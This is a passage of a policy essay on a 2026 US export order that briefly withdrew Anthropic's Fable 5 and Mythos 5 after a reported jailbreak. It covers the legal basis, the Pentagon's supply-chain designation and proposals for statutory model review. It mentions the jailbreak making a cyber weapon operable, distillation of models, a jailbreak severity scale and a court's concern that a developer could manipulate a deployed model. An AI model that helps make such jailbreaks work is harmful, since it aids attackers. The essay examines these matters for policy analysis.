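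The government's case is weakest on whether using a model counts as a release of its technology. American law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

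The government's best reply is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival copy much of what a model can do, access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

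Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, and an answer plainly reaches the user. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. The letter also named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

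The two provisions cited in the letter raise further problems. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people connected with a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the order's breadth better, but it still requires an export to control.

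In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it. Sanctions law reaches further in some respects, and the Treasury already uses it to deny certain cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

On these arguments, the department could probably have kept the weights from Anthropic's foreign employees, but its authority over customers looks doubtful. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026) and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit once its access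 came back, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Anthropic did not sue over the export order, and it had good reason not to even if it expected to win. Suppose a shutdown costs a company $10 million a day. Waiting six months for a judgment would cost about $1.8 billion, while an agreement after 18 days would limit the loss to $180 million. The company should accept conditions that cost up to the difference, about $1.6 billion, even if it is certain the order is unlawful. A judge can suspend an order much sooner than six months, which narrows the difference, but a company can't count on that when the government cites national security. Because Anthropic did not sue, the department can use the same legal theory again without having had to defend it.

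### The government's reasons

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and the order as a reluctant last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

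If Sacks is right about the danger, the case for the order is strong. Asking had failed, a fine would have come after the attacks, and a licensing process with notice and hearings might have taken months. The model was back on sale, with a fix for the flaw, nineteen days after the department's letter.

Anthropic disputes the danger. When it tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, and the United States couldn't have switched it off everywhere.

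These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has not published evidence against them. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the ability was the problem. Officials may have had classified reasons. The public evidence shows that the order got Anthropic to add a safeguard, but not that it made anyone much safer.

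### What happened to the voluntary review

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, press reports summarised by HSF Kramer revealed that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to the public on 9 July.

Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI, so this was formally a request that OpenAI was legally free to decline. But OpenAI knew that Anthropic had reportedly declined a request about Fable 5 and lost permission to serve its customers. Any developer in that position would raise its estimate of h, the chance that the holder really refuses.

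OpenAI might have agreed even without the threat. A model that helps attackers is bad for its reputation, the delay was short, and three months later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any known request from the government. Outsiders can't tell how much the threat mattered, so OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence that asking works. It would be better evidence if a court had first ruled that the department could not use export law this way.

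It is less clear whether the order encourages developers to join the voluntary review. HSF Kramer thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. But Anthropic had already taken part in something much like the review. It gave the government a preview of the model, and officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In the formula from the nuclear cases, a threat adds (h − s)(V − A) to the value of complying, where h is the chance of losing the input after refusing and s is the chance of losing it after complying. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance of an export order whether or not it joins the review, h equals s and the threat gives it no reason to join. The threat does give it a reason to agree if officials later ask it to delay a particular model.

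Officials finished the review framework in August but had still not published it in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework has any of these problems. The administration does not appear to have published a list of participants either, so the best public guide to who is taking part is which developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Five do, and Meta is not one of them.

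### The supply-chain designation

The government had already used its power to refuse against Anthropic, for a very different purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

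On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

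In February the government threatened to deprive Anthropic of customers unless it removed two restrictions that the company regarded as safeguards. In June it withheld permission from Anthropic until the company strengthened a safeguard. Both times the government relied on its power to withhold something. A government can use that power for any aim, so a developer that needs its permission also depends on what it wants.

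The threat also failed. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it kept both restrictions. It told the court that dropping them would undermine its founding purpose, so c was very large. It could also hope that judges would limit the damage, and the California court suspended the measures within about a month.

That court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company could alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She also noted that a day after the formal designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a new contract. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to make its contractors boycott Anthropic.

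The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and has so far won the court case over that designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from performing authorised security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

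On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

This history made people suspicious of the export order. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use model review and export controls to discipline companies as well as to promote safety. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the order came from a different department, which lifted it within three weeks. Other parts of the government were also working with Anthropic on Mythos throughout the spring. The motive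 remains uncertain, and because the department that issued the order gave no public reasons, it can't easily disprove the suspicion.

### Proposals for a statutory process

Many critics of the order accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but object to how it acted here. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration bypassed its own executive order for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Nobody had published a standard that Fable 5 failed, and neither Anthropic nor its customers had useful notice. Users abroad lost a tool they had paid for, although nobody had accused them of anything. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems, lost access to it for two weeks or more.

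Anthropic had already asked for stronger government powers over AI. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models the tests found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power, but wanted Congress to write it into law with a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence.

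Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, and would rather regulate it at home. The bills now before Congress would let a regulator block releases openly, without having to treat a customer's question as an export.

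A statute would need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would score low for added capability, since weaker models could do the same things. Companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator would have to set the thresholds and check the scores itself.

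Notice is harder to provide, because a model that gives attackers a new capability can do a lot of damage during a 30-day hearing. Congress could allow an immediate order that expires after about two weeks unless officials give the developer written reasons and persuade a judge to extend it. Congress could also require officials to test comparable models for the same flaw. Under such a rule, the department could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but to extend the order past 26 June it would have had to explain why GPT-5.5 was still on sale.
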